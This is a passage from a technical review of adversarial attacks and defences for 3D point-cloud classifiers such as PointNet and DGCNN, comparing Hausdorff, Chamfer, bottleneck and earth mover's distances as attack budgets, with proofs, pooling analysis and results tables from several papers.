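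This measure has weaknesses too. It is computed in only one direction, so an attacker can remove all the points from part of the surface without increasing the distance. It also depends on how the surface is reconstructed. If the triangles fill the gap between two slats of a chair, a point floating in that gap counts as being on the chair.

With τ = 0.05, the attack fooled PointNet in 89.8% of cases and PointNet++ in 98.8%. When the same researchers forced every point back onto the mesh, which amounts to τ = 0, the attack fooled each network in about a quarter of cases. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a thin layer around the surface seems to give an attacker most of the freedom they need to move points.

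### Shape attacks and the removal of outliers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attacks survive a simple defence. It computes each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and deletes the points for which this is more than one standard deviation above the cloud's mean. They expected attacks that scatter small changes over the whole cloud to suffer, so they designed three "shape attacks" that make larger but connected changes:

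- Perturbation resampling reconstructs the surface after each gradient step, then spreads the 500 points with the least influence on the network evenly over it. This fills in the stretched areas.
- Adversarial sticks moves the 100 most influential points outwards and joins each one to the surface with a line of points taken from elsewhere in the cloud.
- Adversarial sinks places 30 movable points near the object, each of which pulls the surrounding part of the cloud towards it. The pull fades smoothly with distance.

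The table gives the percentage of correctly classified ModelNet40 objects that each attack made the network misclassify, without and with the defence. Of the first two attacks, which are included for comparison, one has only a global L2 budget of 2 and the other penalises the Chamfer distance.

| Attack | PointNet | With removal | PointNet++ | With removal | DGCNN | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
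| Global L2 | 99.1 | 56.9 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| Chamfer penalty | 100.0 | 49.3 | 97.7 | 62.9 | 99.6 | 46.8 |
| Surface limit, τ = 0.05 | 89.8 | 46.9 | 98.8 | 29.6 | 34.5 | 18.4 |
| Perturbation resampling | 97.5 | 81.6 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| Adversarial sticks | 93.8 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 66.9 |
| Adversarial sinks | 99.9 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 85.5 |
| No attack | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |

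Removing outliers roughly halved the success of the surface-limited attack on PointNet and DGCNN, and cut it by more than two thirds on PointNet++. The success of the shape attacks fell much less. The defence also makes the networks misclassify between 5.6% and 11.0% of clean objects. Removing nearly half of the points made PointNet misclassify more than 20% of clean objects.

Liu and colleagues also ran the global L2 attack with a budget of 1, the same as for the surface-limited attack. Without the defence, it fooled PointNet in 96.9% of cases, compared with 89.8% for the surface-limited attack. With outlier removal, the rates were 46.6% and 46.9% for PointNet, and 30.5% and 29.6% for PointNet++. So once the defence was in place, keeping within 0.05 of the surface made little difference to the attacker's success rate, even though the surface-limited attack took only 20 steps and the global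 attack took 100.

Comparisons between the other rows need more care because some of the attacks search for a suitable penalty weight and can make larger changes when necessary, while others have a fixed budget. Liu and colleagues call a direct comparison between the two kinds unfair.

The shape attacks also resist defences by making changes that would exceed a tight Hausdorff limit. A stick can extend up to 0.5 along each axis, but any stick that stands straight out from the surface by more than 0.05 breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues see a trade-off between hiding a change and making it survive a defence. They suggest small changes for attacks on digital data and shape attacks for physical objects that a sensor will scan, but they tested only digital clouds.

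### An average limit of 30 centimetres

The Chamfer distance can also serve as a hard limit, but single points can then move farther than the stated distance. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) deformed cars in LiDAR scans of real streets to train more robust driving systems. They compared their method with two existing attacks and gave both attacks a limit of 30 centimetres, which is about 0.12 of the radius of a sphere around their standard 4.6-metre-long car. One attack applied the limit to each point's movement, and the other applied it to the Chamfer distance of the whole car.

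Suppose the scan of a car has 200 points. A Chamfer limit of 30 centimetres lets the points' nearest-point distances add up to 60 metres, so twenty points could each end up 3 metres from the original car if the other 180 stayed in place. A Hausdorff limit of 30 centimetres would keep each of those twenty points within 30 centimetres of the original car.

Lehner and colleagues note that single points can exceed the limit, and that the Chamfer attack did roughly this, moving only a few points a long way. It caused the detector to miss or misplace 99.8% of the cars, compared with 95.9% for the attack with the per-point limit. Both attacks have a budget of "30 cm", so a reader who saw only that number would think they were equally constrained.

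The same loophole exists in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019), which also states its attack budget as a Chamfer distance.

### How the definitions differ between papers

Some papers use the two-way versions even when the attack only shifts points. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) does this, and cites seven earlier works that use the Chamfer distance and six that use the Hausdorff distance. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) uses a two-way Chamfer distance for added points. The old-to-new half is always zero for added points, so the two-way version gives the same result as the one-way version.

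Other papers mix conventions within one formula. *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality* (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2023) adds an unsquared Hausdorff distance to a squared Chamfer distance. If every point moves 0.05 and stays nearest to its old position, the Hausdorff term is 0.05, twenty times the Chamfer term of 0.0025. The ratio is even larger if only a few points move.

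| Work | Measure | Direction | Squared? | Measured to | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Hausdorff | New to old | Yes | Points | Penalty |
| Xiang and colleagues | Chamfer | New to old | Yes | Points | Penalty |
| Liu, Yu and Su | Hausdorff | New to old | No | Surface | Hard limit of 0.05 |
| Liu, Yu and Su | Chamfer | New to old | No | Points | Penalty |
| *Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* | Hausdorff | New to old | No | Points | Hard limit |
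| *Geometric Adversarial Attacks* | Hausdorff | New to old | Yes | Points | Penalty, tried and dropped |
| Liu, Zheng and Wang | Hausdorff | Larger of both | No | Points | Penalty and quality score |
| Liu, Zheng and Wang | Chamfer | Larger of both | Yes | Points | Penalty and quality score |
| *LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* | Chamfer | Sum of both | No | Points | Constraint on added points |
| Lehner and colleagues | Chamfer | New to old | No | Points | Penalty and hard limit of 30 cm |
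| Naderi and Bajić | Hausdorff | Old to new in the formula, new to old in the text | Yes | Points | Definition in a survey |
| Naderi and Bajić | Chamfer | Sum of both, not averaged | Yes | Points | Definition in a survey |

The mismatch in the survey by Naderi and Bajić matters in practice because they recommend the Hausdorff distance for attacks that add or drop points, but their formula gives zero for any attack that only adds points, however far away they are. Lehner and colleagues have the reverse mismatch, with a formula for the Chamfer attack that runs from new to old and a description that runs from old to new.

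The table's point-to-point Hausdorff definitions give four different distances for the four-point square: 0.09 under Xiang and colleagues' definition, 0.3 under the same definition without squaring, 0.7 under the symmetric version and 0.49 under the survey's formula.

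## When a per-point bound and a Hausdorff bound allow the same inputs

Lorenz and colleagues wrote a program that proves networks robust under the per-point l∞ bound, which confines each point to a cube. They remark that this bound "corresponds to the commonly studied Hausdorff distance" in research on 3D attacks. If that were so, a proof of robustness under the per-point bound would also hold under a Hausdorff bound. They give no argument for the remark and don't specify which Hausdorff distance they mean, but their proofs for the per-point bound don't depend on the remark.

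They cite four attack papers in support. At least two use the Hausdorff distance because it behaves differently from a norm. Xiang and colleagues need it for added points, which have no original point to be compared with. In their paper on shape attacks, Liu and colleagues object that norms don't encourage points to slide across a surface. One of their attacks uses both kinds of limit, a penalty on the Chamfer distance and a hard l∞ bound. The l∞ bound is very loose because it lets each coordinate change by almost 1, the radius of the sphere.

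A per-point bound always implies a Hausdorff bound, but the reverse holds only if the points are far enough apart for the chosen ε.

### One set of balls, three rules

If we draw a ball of radius ε around each of the N original points, the two bounds differ only in how they let an attacker distribute N new points among these balls.

- Under the per-point Euclidean bound, new point 1 must lie in ball 1, new point 2 in ball 2, and so on.
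- Under a bottleneck bound, there must be some way to assign the new points to the balls, one to each, in any order.
- Under the symmetric Hausdorff bound, every new point must lie in at least one ball, and every ball must contain at least one new point.

The bottleneck distance is the largest displacement that remains after the best possible one-to-one pairing of old and new points:

B(S, S′) = min over pairings π of ( max over i of |x_i − x′_π(i)| ).

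For any given ε, a standard matching algorithm can decide whether a one-to-one assignment within ε exists without trying all N! pairings. The bottleneck distance ignores the order of the rows, as the Hausdorff distance does, but accounts for how many points are in each place, as a per-point bound does.

The Hausdorff rule requires each ball to contain at least one new point but doesn't limit how many. One ball may hold 500 points, and a single new point where three balls overlap satisfies the requirement for all three. The new-to-old distance that Xiang and colleagues use is even looser, because it allows empty balls.

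### From the per-point bound to the Hausdorff bound

For any attack that shifts N points, four quantities always come in the same order:

H(S, S′) ≤ B(S, S′) ≤ max over i of |δ_i| ≤ √3 · ‖Δ‖∞,

where ‖Δ‖∞ is the largest change in any coordinate of any point. The proof needs only the definitions and comes from no particular paper. It is easiest to read from right to left.

1. A point moves at most √3 times its largest coordinate change, because it stays inside its cube.
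2. One of the N! pairings joins every old point to its own new position. The best pairing can't be worse than this one, so B is at most the largest displacement.
3. In the best pairing, every old point has a new partner within B, so its nearest new point is no farther away than that. The same holds for every new point and its old partner. Both directed Hausdorff distances are therefore at most B, and so is the larger of the two.

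Every cloud that the l∞ bound allows with ε = 0.05 is thus within a symmetric Hausdorff distance of 0.087 of the original. The factor √3 can't be made smaller, because all four quantities equal √3·ε when an attacker moves one isolated point by (ε, ε, ε) and leaves the rest in place. The factor arises only because the l∞ norm measures the largest coordinate difference, while the Hausdorff distance uses Euclidean distance. If both used the largest coordinate difference, the factor would be 1.

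A network that is robust to every cloud within a symmetric Hausdorff distance of 0.087 is therefore also robust to every cloud in the cube with ε = 0.05. Lorenz and colleagues prove robustness in the cube, but the chain of inequalities doesn't extend such a proof to any Hausdorff bound.

### Swapping, sliding and collapsing

Three examples show how far apart these quantities can be.

When two points at a distance of 1 swap places, each moves by 1, but the bottleneck and Hausdorff distances between the original and new clouds are both 0. This difference doesn't matter for a permutation-invariant network. If such a network withstands every cloud allowed by the per-point Euclidean bound, it also withstands every cloud within the same bottleneck distance, because the rows of any such cloud can be reordered to satisfy the per-point bound.

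In the second example, a thin rail has 100 points, at 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. The attacker slides every second point in the left half, at 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.49, to the right by 0.505. These 25 points land at 0.515, 0.535, …, 0.995, each 0.005 from an original point. Each position they left is 0.01 from an unmoved point. The symmetric Hausdorff distance is therefore 0.01, about a fiftieth of the distance the points moved.

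Relabelling the points doesn't make this change small. There are 26 old points from 0 to 0.25 but only 25 new points to the left of 0.50, so at least one of those old points must be paired with a new point at least 0.25 away. Pairing the points in order from left to right leaves no pair more than 0.25 apart, so the bottleneck distance is exactly 0.25. With 10,000 points on the same rail, the same change would give a Hausdorff distance of 0.0001 but still a bottleneck distance of about 0.25. No fixed factor can therefore convert a Hausdorff bound into a bottleneck bound.

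In the third example, all the points of the rail move to the point at 0. Every new point coincides with an old one, so the new-to-old Hausdorff distance is 0 even though the rail's shape is lost. The old-to-new distance is 0.99.

| Change | Largest displacement | Bottleneck | Symmetric Hausdorff | New-to-old Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points swap places | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 of 100 points slide along the rail | 0.505 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
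| All points collapse onto one | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The formula of Xiang and colleagues also gives a collapse a distance of zero. This is harmless as long as the attacker only adds points, but it becomes a problem when someone applies the new-to-old distance to shifted points, as Liu and colleagues do with their distance to the surface. Their separate global L2 budget of 1 rules out a collapse, because moving 1,024 random points on the unit sphere onto one of them would take an L2 distance of about 45.

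### Half the smallest spacing

The sliding attack works because the points on the rail are close together compared with the distances the attack creates. When the points are farther apart, the Hausdorff and bottleneck bounds allow the same inputs.

Let s be the smallest distance between any two old points. If both clouds have N points and the old-to-new Hausdorff distance r is less than s/2, then each old point has exactly one new point within r, and the bottleneck distance and the symmetric Hausdorff distance both equal r.

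The proof starts with a ball of radius r around each old point. The centres are at least s apart, which is more than 2r, so no two balls overlap. Every old point has a new point within r, so each ball contains at least one new point. There are N balls and N new points, so each ball contains exactly one. Pairing each old point with the new point in its ball gives no displacement greater than r, so B is at most r. By the chain of inequalities, B is at least H, and H is at least r, so all three are equal.

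The condition concerns the old-to-new distance. A limit on the new-to-old distance can't replace it, however small, because it would still allow a collapse.

The threshold of s/2 cannot be raised. For example, three old points on a line at 0, 0.1 and 1 give s = 0.1. Suppose an attacker places the new points at 0.05, 1 and 1.05. The first new point is 0.05 from both of the first two old points, so the other two new points can both be near 1. The Hausdorff distance is s/2, or 0.05, but the bottleneck distance is 0.9.

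Below the threshold, the remark by Lorenz and colleagues can be made exact. A permutation-invariant network is robust to every change of up to r per point if and only if it is robust to replacing the cloud with any N-point cloud within a symmetric Hausdorff distance of r. A proof of robustness for the cube with ε = r is also enough, because the cube contains the ball. Both clouds must have the same number of points, since an added point could go into a ball that already holds one.

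### How close together the points of a cloud are

The condition depends on the smallest spacing in the cloud, not the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, because a single close pair is enough to break it. Two random points on the unit sphere are within d of each other with probability d²/4. A cloud of N points has about N²/2 pairs, so on average about N²d²/8 of them are closer than d. This number reaches 1 at d = √8/N, so the smallest spacing is typically about that size. It shrinks as 1/N, much faster than the average distance to a nearest neighbour, which shrinks as 1/√N.

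The condition at a given ε requires all points to be at least 2ε apart. By the same reasoning, a random cloud meets it with probability about exp(−N²ε²/2). The table applies these formulas to ε = 0.01.

| Points | Typical smallest spacing | Half of it | Pairs closer than 0.02 | Chance that the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 256 | 0.011 | 0.0055 | 3.3 | 4% |
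| 1,024 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 52 | practically zero |
| 2,048 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 210 | practically zero |

Lorenz and colleagues used ε = 0.01 on clouds of 64, 256 and 2,048 points. For points on a sphere, the chance that the two bounds allow the same inputs would be 82% at 64 points and almost zero at the larger sizes. For an object with a quarter of the sphere's area, the chance at 64 points would be 44%.

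For a cloud of the usual 1,024 points to have an 82% chance of meeting the condition, ε would have to be about 0.0006. Attack papers use far larger budgets. With ε = 0.05, even a cloud of 64 random points meets the condition less than 1% of the time.

These figures assume that a program scatters the points at random. Farthest point sampling instead picks each new point as far as possible from those already chosen. If it picks 1,024 points from the whole unit sphere, no two can be closer than about 0.0625. When it picks the last point, at distance d from the nearest of the other 1,023, no place on the sphere is farther than d from all of them. Discs of radius d around those 1,023 points therefore cover the sphere, so their total area, 1,023·πd², must be at least the sphere's area, 4π, which makes d at least about 0.0625. Half of that is 0.031, so the bounds would coincide at ε = 0.01 but not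 necessarily at 0.05. Whether a per-point result can stand in for a Hausdorff result therefore depends on how the researchers sampled their objects.

When the condition fails, the attacker doesn't gain complete freedom at once. For each pair of old points closer than 2ε, one new point halfway between them can serve both balls, which frees the other point to move into any other ball. To estimate how many points an attacker can free in this way, count only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour, so that no point belongs to two pairs. For two points at distance d to form such a pair, no third point may lie within d of either. On the unit sphere, the share of points in such pairs with a distance of at most d is about

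0.62 · (1 − exp(−0.40 · N · d²)).

For 1,024 points and ε = 0.01, this gives about 48 pairs within 0.02, so the attacker can move about 48 points, or 5% of the cloud, to the far side of the object. For ε = 0.05, there are about 310 pairs within 0.1, so the attacker can move at least 30% of the cloud this way. A per-point bound with the same ε would allow none of these moves.

### What max pooling does with the freed points

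The Hausdorff bound still requires each freed point to stay within ε of some original point, which severely limits how much these points can affect a network that uses max pooling.

Suppose each feature is L-Lipschitz, so moving a point by a distance t changes the feature by at most L·t. Then each pooled feature changes by at most L·H(S, S′) between S and S′. The features computed by PointNet's per-point perceptron are L-Lipschitz for some L, because the perceptron only forms weighted sums and sets negative results to zero.

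To see why, take one feature and let x be the point in the old cloud where it is largest. Some point y in the new cloud lies within H of x, so the feature at y is at most L·H lower than at x. The new maximum is at least the value at y, so the maximum falls by at most L·H. By the same argument with the clouds swapped, it rises by at most L·H.

In the rail example, suppose the only feature is a point's position, so L is 1. The 25 sliding points move by 0.505, but the maximum rises only from 0.99 to 0.995. Unlike Qi and colleagues' theorem about critical points, the Lipschitz bound also covers clouds in which the critical points move.

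In the proof, the old-to-new Hausdorff distance limits how far a pooled feature can fall, and the new-to-old distance limits how far it can rise. Xiang and colleagues use the new-to-old distance for added points. Added points can only raise pooled features, so this distance limits the attack's whole effect on them. When points are shifted, it doesn't limit how far the features can fall, and collapsing the cloud to a single point reduces every feature to its value there.

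Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) prove a similar result for the whole pooled vector in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*. The max-pooled vectors of two sets of feature vectors differ by at most √d times the symmetric Hausdorff distance between the sets, where d is the number of features. The factor √d appears because they measure the difference as a Euclidean distance, and all d features can differ at once. For PointNet's 1,024 features, √d is 32. To bound a complete network, they multiply √d by the Lipschitz constants of the perceptrons before and after the pooling.

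Such a bound can in principle guarantee a prediction. If each score changes by at most c·H, and the top score leads the next by g, the prediction can't change as long as H is below g/(2c). But c may be so large that the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Nikolentzos and Skianis point out that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer perceptron, so researchers usually work with upper bounds. They also compared their bounds with the actual differences between 4,950 pairs of ModelNet40 clouds. The bounds were relatively loose for max pooling alone and very loose for small networks with max pooling.

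Another argument supports the remark by Lorenz and colleagues without any condition on the spacing. It follows from the three rules about balls and, again, is not taken from a particular paper. Suppose a proof method calculates a lowest and a highest possible value of a feature for each ball. If the range is 0.2 to 0.4 in the first ball and 0.3 to 0.9 in the second, the maximum over the new points lies between 0.3 and 0.9 under both the per-point bound and the symmetric Hausdorff bound. The maximum is at least 0.3 because the second ball contains a new point, and at most 0.9 because no new point lies outside the balls.

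A proof that uses only these ranges from the pooling step onwards therefore covers every cloud within a symmetric Hausdorff distance of ε, whatever the number of points. Lorenz and colleagues' verifier also tracks how pooled features depend on particular points. A Hausdorff bound doesn't preserve those links, so their certificates don't automatically cover all of these clouds.

PointNet remains continuous in the Hausdorff distance even with its T-nets, the auxiliary networks that compute matrices from the whole cloud. Like the main network, T-nets process each point separately and then use max pooling, so a change to the cloud that is small in Hausdorff distance changes their matrices only slightly. They do increase the overall Lipschitz constant.

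The bound for max pooling doesn't apply to networks such as DGCNN, which compute features from each point and its k nearest neighbours. If k freed points move right next to an old point, they replace all of its neighbours. Features that depended on the old neighbours can then change abruptly, even though the cloud has barely changed in Hausdorff distance.

### Average pooling and the number of points in each place

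Some networks average each feature over all points instead of taking the maximum, and Lorenz and colleagues tested both kinds. Unlike the Hausdorff distance, an average depends on how many points lie in each place. When the 25 points slide along the rail, the average position rises by 0.126, from 0.495 to 0.621, which is more than twelve times the Hausdorff distance.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose a cloud of 1,024 points consists of two tight clusters, each 0.001 wide, with 512 points near x = 0 and 512 near x = 1. An attacker moves 511 points from the first cluster to the second. Both clusters still contain at least one point, so the symmetric Hausdorff distance is at most 0.001. The largest x coordinate also changes by at most 0.001, but the average x coordinate rises from about 0.5 to about 0.999.

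Nikolentzos and Skianis prove, with only three vectors in each set, that average pooling is not Lipschitz in the Hausdorff distance, even when both clouds have the same number of points. In one dimension, their example could have old points at −0.5, 0.5 and 0.501, and new points at −0.5, 0.5 and −0.501. The Hausdorff distance is 0.001, but the average shifts by 0.334. Spreading the outer points farther apart or bringing the close ones nearer together can make the ratio of the shift to the Hausdorff distance arbitrarily large.

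The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, suits average pooling. Each cloud is given a total mass of 1, spread equally over its points, and the distance is the least average distance this mass has to travel to turn one cloud into the other. For clouds with the same number of points, it is the average displacement under the pairing that minimizes that average, so it can't exceed the bottleneck distance. If the features are L-Lipschitz, each pooled feature changes by at most L times the earth mover's distance, and so by at most L times the largest displacement.

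A per-point bound thus limits how much the output of either max or average pooling can change, while a Hausdorff bound does so only for max pooling. For a network with average pooling, a proof for the cube may give little assurance under a Hausdorff bound when the points are less than 2ε apart.

Nikolentzos and Skianis also study a "matching distance". For two clouds of N points each, it is the smallest total displacement over all one-to-one pairings, which is N times the earth mover's distance. The bottleneck distance minimizes the largest displacement instead of the total. The table lists the Lipschitz constants they derive for clouds of exactly N points with d features each.

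| Distance between the sets of features | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Hausdorff | √d | none |
| Earth mover's | N | 1 |
| Matching | 1 | 1/N |

If the clouds may differ in size, max pooling is Lipschitz only in the Hausdorff distance and average pooling only in the earth mover's distance, so only two of these constants still hold.

The same researchers took the point farthest from the origin across all the ModelNet40 test clouds and added it to every cloud. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points for a small network with max pooling and by 2.0 for one with average pooling. The Hausdorff distance between the original and new clouds is the added point's distance from the nearest original point. The earth mover's distance is at most the added point's average distance from the N original points, divided by N + 1, which is tiny when the cloud has many points.

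They made the opposite kind of change to film reviews, represented as sets of word vectors, by adding a little random noise to every vector. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points with max pooling and by 13.6 with average pooling. The two tests used different data, so the sizes of their drops aren't comparable. Within each test, though, the ranking fits the theory that max pooling is vulnerable to a single distant point and average pooling to small changes that add up over the whole set.

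### What each kind of pooling can represent

The link between pooling and distance also determines which functions a network can learn. The approximation theorem of Qi and colleagues covers functions that take sets of exactly n points in a unit cube and are continuous in the Hausdorff distance. Their proof considers a worst case in which the network divides space into small cells and its features record which cells contain points. These features describe the shape to within the width of a cell, but don't record how many points each cell contains.

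The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the trained network may not have a small Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness.

Bueno and Hylton (2021) compared the two kinds of pooling in a common framework in *On the Representation Power of Set Pooling Networks*. According to *On Transferring Transferability* (2025), they showed that PointNet can approximate all set functions that are uniformly continuous in the Hausdorff distance, and that networks with average pooling can do the same for the Wasserstein-1 distance. Xie and Tong (2025), in the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning*, add that PointNet can't in general approximate averages such as an object's centre of mass. This is consistent with PointNet depending only on which cells are occupied, since the centre of mass also depends on how many points each cell contains.

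*On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) reports Bueno and Hylton's finding that, if sets may be of any size, constant functions are the only ones both kinds of network can approximate.

To see why, take a function that both kinds of network can approximate, and two clouds, a chair and a table. A mixed cloud with a million near-copies of every chair point and one copy of every table point has almost all of its mass in the chair. Its earth mover's distance from the chair is therefore tiny, and the function gives nearly the same value for both. A second mixed cloud with the numbers reversed has nearly the same value as the table. The two mixed clouds occupy almost the same positions, so the Hausdorff distance between them is close to zero and their values must also be nearly equal. The chair and the table therefore have the same value, and so does every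 other pair of objects. The argument needs clouds of unlimited size. In a cloud of 1,024 points, even a single table point holds about 0.1% of the mass, and neither the attacker nor the network designer can make that share smaller.

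## What attack and defence experiments show under different measures

Attack papers usually limit or penalise one or two distances and then score the resulting point clouds with several others. These scores show that a change that is small under one measure is often not small under another. This raises the question of which measure, if any, matches what people notice.

### Stray points within a per-point bound

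A per-point bound does not restrict the direction of movement, so it allows stray points. Suppose neighbouring points on a tabletop are 0.028 apart, and an attacker lifts one by 0.05. The distance to its nearest neighbour roughly doubles, to √(0.028² + 0.05²), or 0.057. The cloud still satisfies the bound with ε = 0.05, but the lifted point is now above the table, where a filter can find it.

The usual filter is outlier removal, which roughly halved the success of several attacks by Liu and colleagues. Jung and colleagues tested it against a wider range of attacks, and the table gives the percentage of ModelNet40 objects that DGCNN still classified correctly. DGCNN correctly classifies 90.1% of clean objects without the filter and 87.5% with it.

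| Attack | No defence | With outlier removal |
|---|---|---|
| IFGM (repeated gradient steps) | 32.3 | 87.2 |
| PGD | 30.6 | 87.1 |
| Shape-invariant | 0.9 | 74.9 |
| GeoA3 | 0.0 | 72.9 |
| HiT-ADV | 19.7 | 47.2 |
| AdvPC | 0.9 | 41.2 |
| KNN | 1.9 | 31.7 |

The filter removes almost all the effect of IFGM and PGD, which only follow the gradient. It is much less effective against KNN, a 2020 attack that penalises any point for moving away from its neighbours. An attacker who expects the filter can evidently keep much of the attack's effect.

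### Three ways to avoid stray points

In 2022, Qidong Huang and colleagues published the shape-invariant attack, which restricts the direction each point can move so that it slides along the surface. On a tabletop, a point could move sideways but not upwards. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack still leaves some outliers. One possible reason is that a straight sideways step takes a point off a curved surface.

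HiT-ADV (2024) deforms parts of the object that strongly influence the network and have complex surfaces, where changes are hard to notice. Each deformation is largest at its centre and fades smoothly with distance, so neighbouring points move together and fewer of them stand out.

The combined penalty in *Eidos*, also from 2024, includes the L2 norm, the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, and the change in local curvature. The curvature at a point is how far the directions to its neighbours tilt out of the surface, on average. It is 0 on a flat tabletop and larger at a corner.

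A step that reduces one of these measures may increase another or undo the misclassification. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation to remove from each gradient the part it shares with the others. A small step along what remains leaves the other quantities almost unchanged. The attack then reduces the measures in turn. In their experiments, some of the measures conflicted.

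### Sparse cooperative perturbation

Tang and colleagues call their attack with small groups of points, published in December 2025, sparse cooperative perturbation (SCP). It chooses and moves the points in three steps:

1. Rank the points by the size of their gradients and keep the top 256.
2. Build a group from these, one point at a time. A point may join only if the loss still curves upwards, or very nearly so, in every direction in which the group can move.
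3. Optimise the displacements of the group to cause an error with as little distortion as possible.

The attack minimises this loss, which falls as the network gets closer to an error. Where the loss curves upwards, a blend of several displacements gives a lower loss than the average of their separate losses, which is why the points work well together. (Tang and colleagues print this inequality the other way round, but the selection rule itself favours the attacker.)

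SCP always fooled PointNet and DGCNN, as well as two newer networks, Point Transformer and Mamba3D, the latter of which processes the points as a sequence. The table gives the results on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points.

| Network | Points moved | Hausdorff | Chamfer | Global L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34 | 0.0032 | 0.00007 | 0.52 |
| DGCNN | 62 | 0.0084 | 0.00011 | 1.38 |
| Point Transformer | 52 | 0.0088 | 0.00010 | 0.80 |
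| Mamba3D | 49 | 0.0079 | 0.00008 | 1.01 |

Tang and colleagues don't state whether they square the Hausdorff distance, but their values make sense only if they do. For PointNet, a global norm of 0.52 spread over 34 points means that each moved about 0.09, so they could hardly all have ended up within the reported 0.0032 of an original point. The square root, 0.056, is much more plausible.

On ScanObjectNN, a set of real scans, SCP also succeeded every time and moved between 32 and 60 points. The best earlier sparse attack in the comparison fooled PointNet on 89.4% of ModelNet40 objects with 36 points, and DGCNN on 73.6% with 138 points.

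Tang and colleagues also tried SCP on physical objects. They restricted the group to points close together, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to the object and scanned the result. PointNet misclassified the patched objects they show, but they give no success rate. They did not test SCP against any defence.

### The same attacks in opposite orders

When Tang and colleagues compared SCP with attacks that move most or all of the points, every attack reached 100% success. The table gives the distortion for Point Transformer on ModelNet40. AOF is a 2022 attack that works on the cloud's frequency content.

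| Attack | Hausdorff | Chamfer | Global L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.0088 | 0.00010 | 0.80 |
| AOF | 0.0116 | 0.00318 | 3.07 |
| PGD | 0.0172 | 0.00245 | 2.58 |
| Shape-invariant | 0.0304 | 0.00135 | 1.81 |
| GeoA3 | 0.0330 | 0.00078 | 0.97 |
| IFGM | 0.0556 | 0.00075 | 1.08 |

SCP ranks as the least noticeable attack under all three measures. The Hausdorff distance and the Chamfer distance rank the other five in exactly opposite orders. AOF moves all 1,024 points by about 0.1 but leaves none of them very far from the object. IFGM moves points much less on average, but its farthest point is about 0.24 from the object. A paper would therefore rank AOF as the least noticeable of the five if it reported only the Hausdorff distance, and as the most noticeable if it reported only the Chamfer distance.

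SCP doesn't have the best result in every comparison. On DGCNN, the shape-invariant attack has a slightly lower L2 norm (1.35), and on Mamba3D, AOF has a lower Hausdorff distance (0.0071).

The measures conflict even when used to compare different settings of the same attack. Tang and colleagues limited the number of points that SCP could move when attacking PointNet.

| Points moved | Success rate | Hausdorff | Chamfer | Global L2 | Earth mover's |
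|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.0606 | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.0268 | 0.00007 | 0.44 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.0192 | 0.00006 | 0.44 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.0091 | 0.00008 | 0.48 | 0.0018 |
| About 30 | 100% | 0.0032 | 0.00007 | 0.52 | 0.0020 |

Moving about 30 points instead of 2 divides the Hausdorff distance by 19, triples the earth mover's distance and hardly changes the Chamfer distance. When only two points move, each moves about 0.32, nearly a third of the sphere's radius. These distances don't measure whether people notice two points moved far more easily than thirty moved slightly.

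The Hausdorff distance can be small even when an attack deletes much of the cloud. An attack that removed 413 points at random from clouds of 1,024 had a Hausdorff distance of 0.0025, lower than the 0.0032 for SCP, which moved 34 points. Most of the deleted points had close neighbours that remained, so losing 40% of the cloud had little effect on the Hausdorff distance. The Chamfer distance was about nine times as large for the deletion attack as for SCP.

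### Topo-ADV

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, April 2026) proposed an attack on an object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A point cloud has no loops as such, so the paper uses persistent homology, which can be pictured as growing a ball around every point. On a mug, the balls around the handle join to form a loop. As the balls keep growing, they fill the hole and the loop disappears. The loop's lifetime is the range of ball sizes over which it exists.

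Topo-ADV first shortens the longest lifetimes, then lengthens them. At the same time, it pushes the network towards an error and penalises changes in the Chamfer distance, curvature, surface direction and smoothness. After each step, it removes the part of every displacement perpendicular to the surface and limits the rest to a Euclidean length of ε = 0.55 per point.

On ModelNet40 it fooled PointNet in 99.86% of cases and DGCNN in 100%. On ShapeNet Part and ScanObjectNN it fooled both networks every time.

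The budget of 0.55 is very large, more than half the radius of the unit sphere to which clouds are usually scaled. Moving points along the tangent doesn't make this harmless, because a step of 0.55 from a point on the unit sphere ends 0.14 above it. Nampoothiry and colleagues describe the attack as effective under small budgets, but 0.55 was the smallest they tested, and the others were 0.75 and 1.0.

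The topology term also seems to have little effect on the success rate. With the classification term alone, the attack fooled PointNet in 99.19% of cases. Adding the topology term gave 99.09%, and adding the geometric penalties as well gave 99.86%. The attack changes the topology, mostly the enclosed cavities, but Nampoothiry and colleagues don't report how much an ordinary attack would change it.

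They compare their clouds with those of CFG, an attack from 2025:

| Attack | Chamfer | Hausdorff | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
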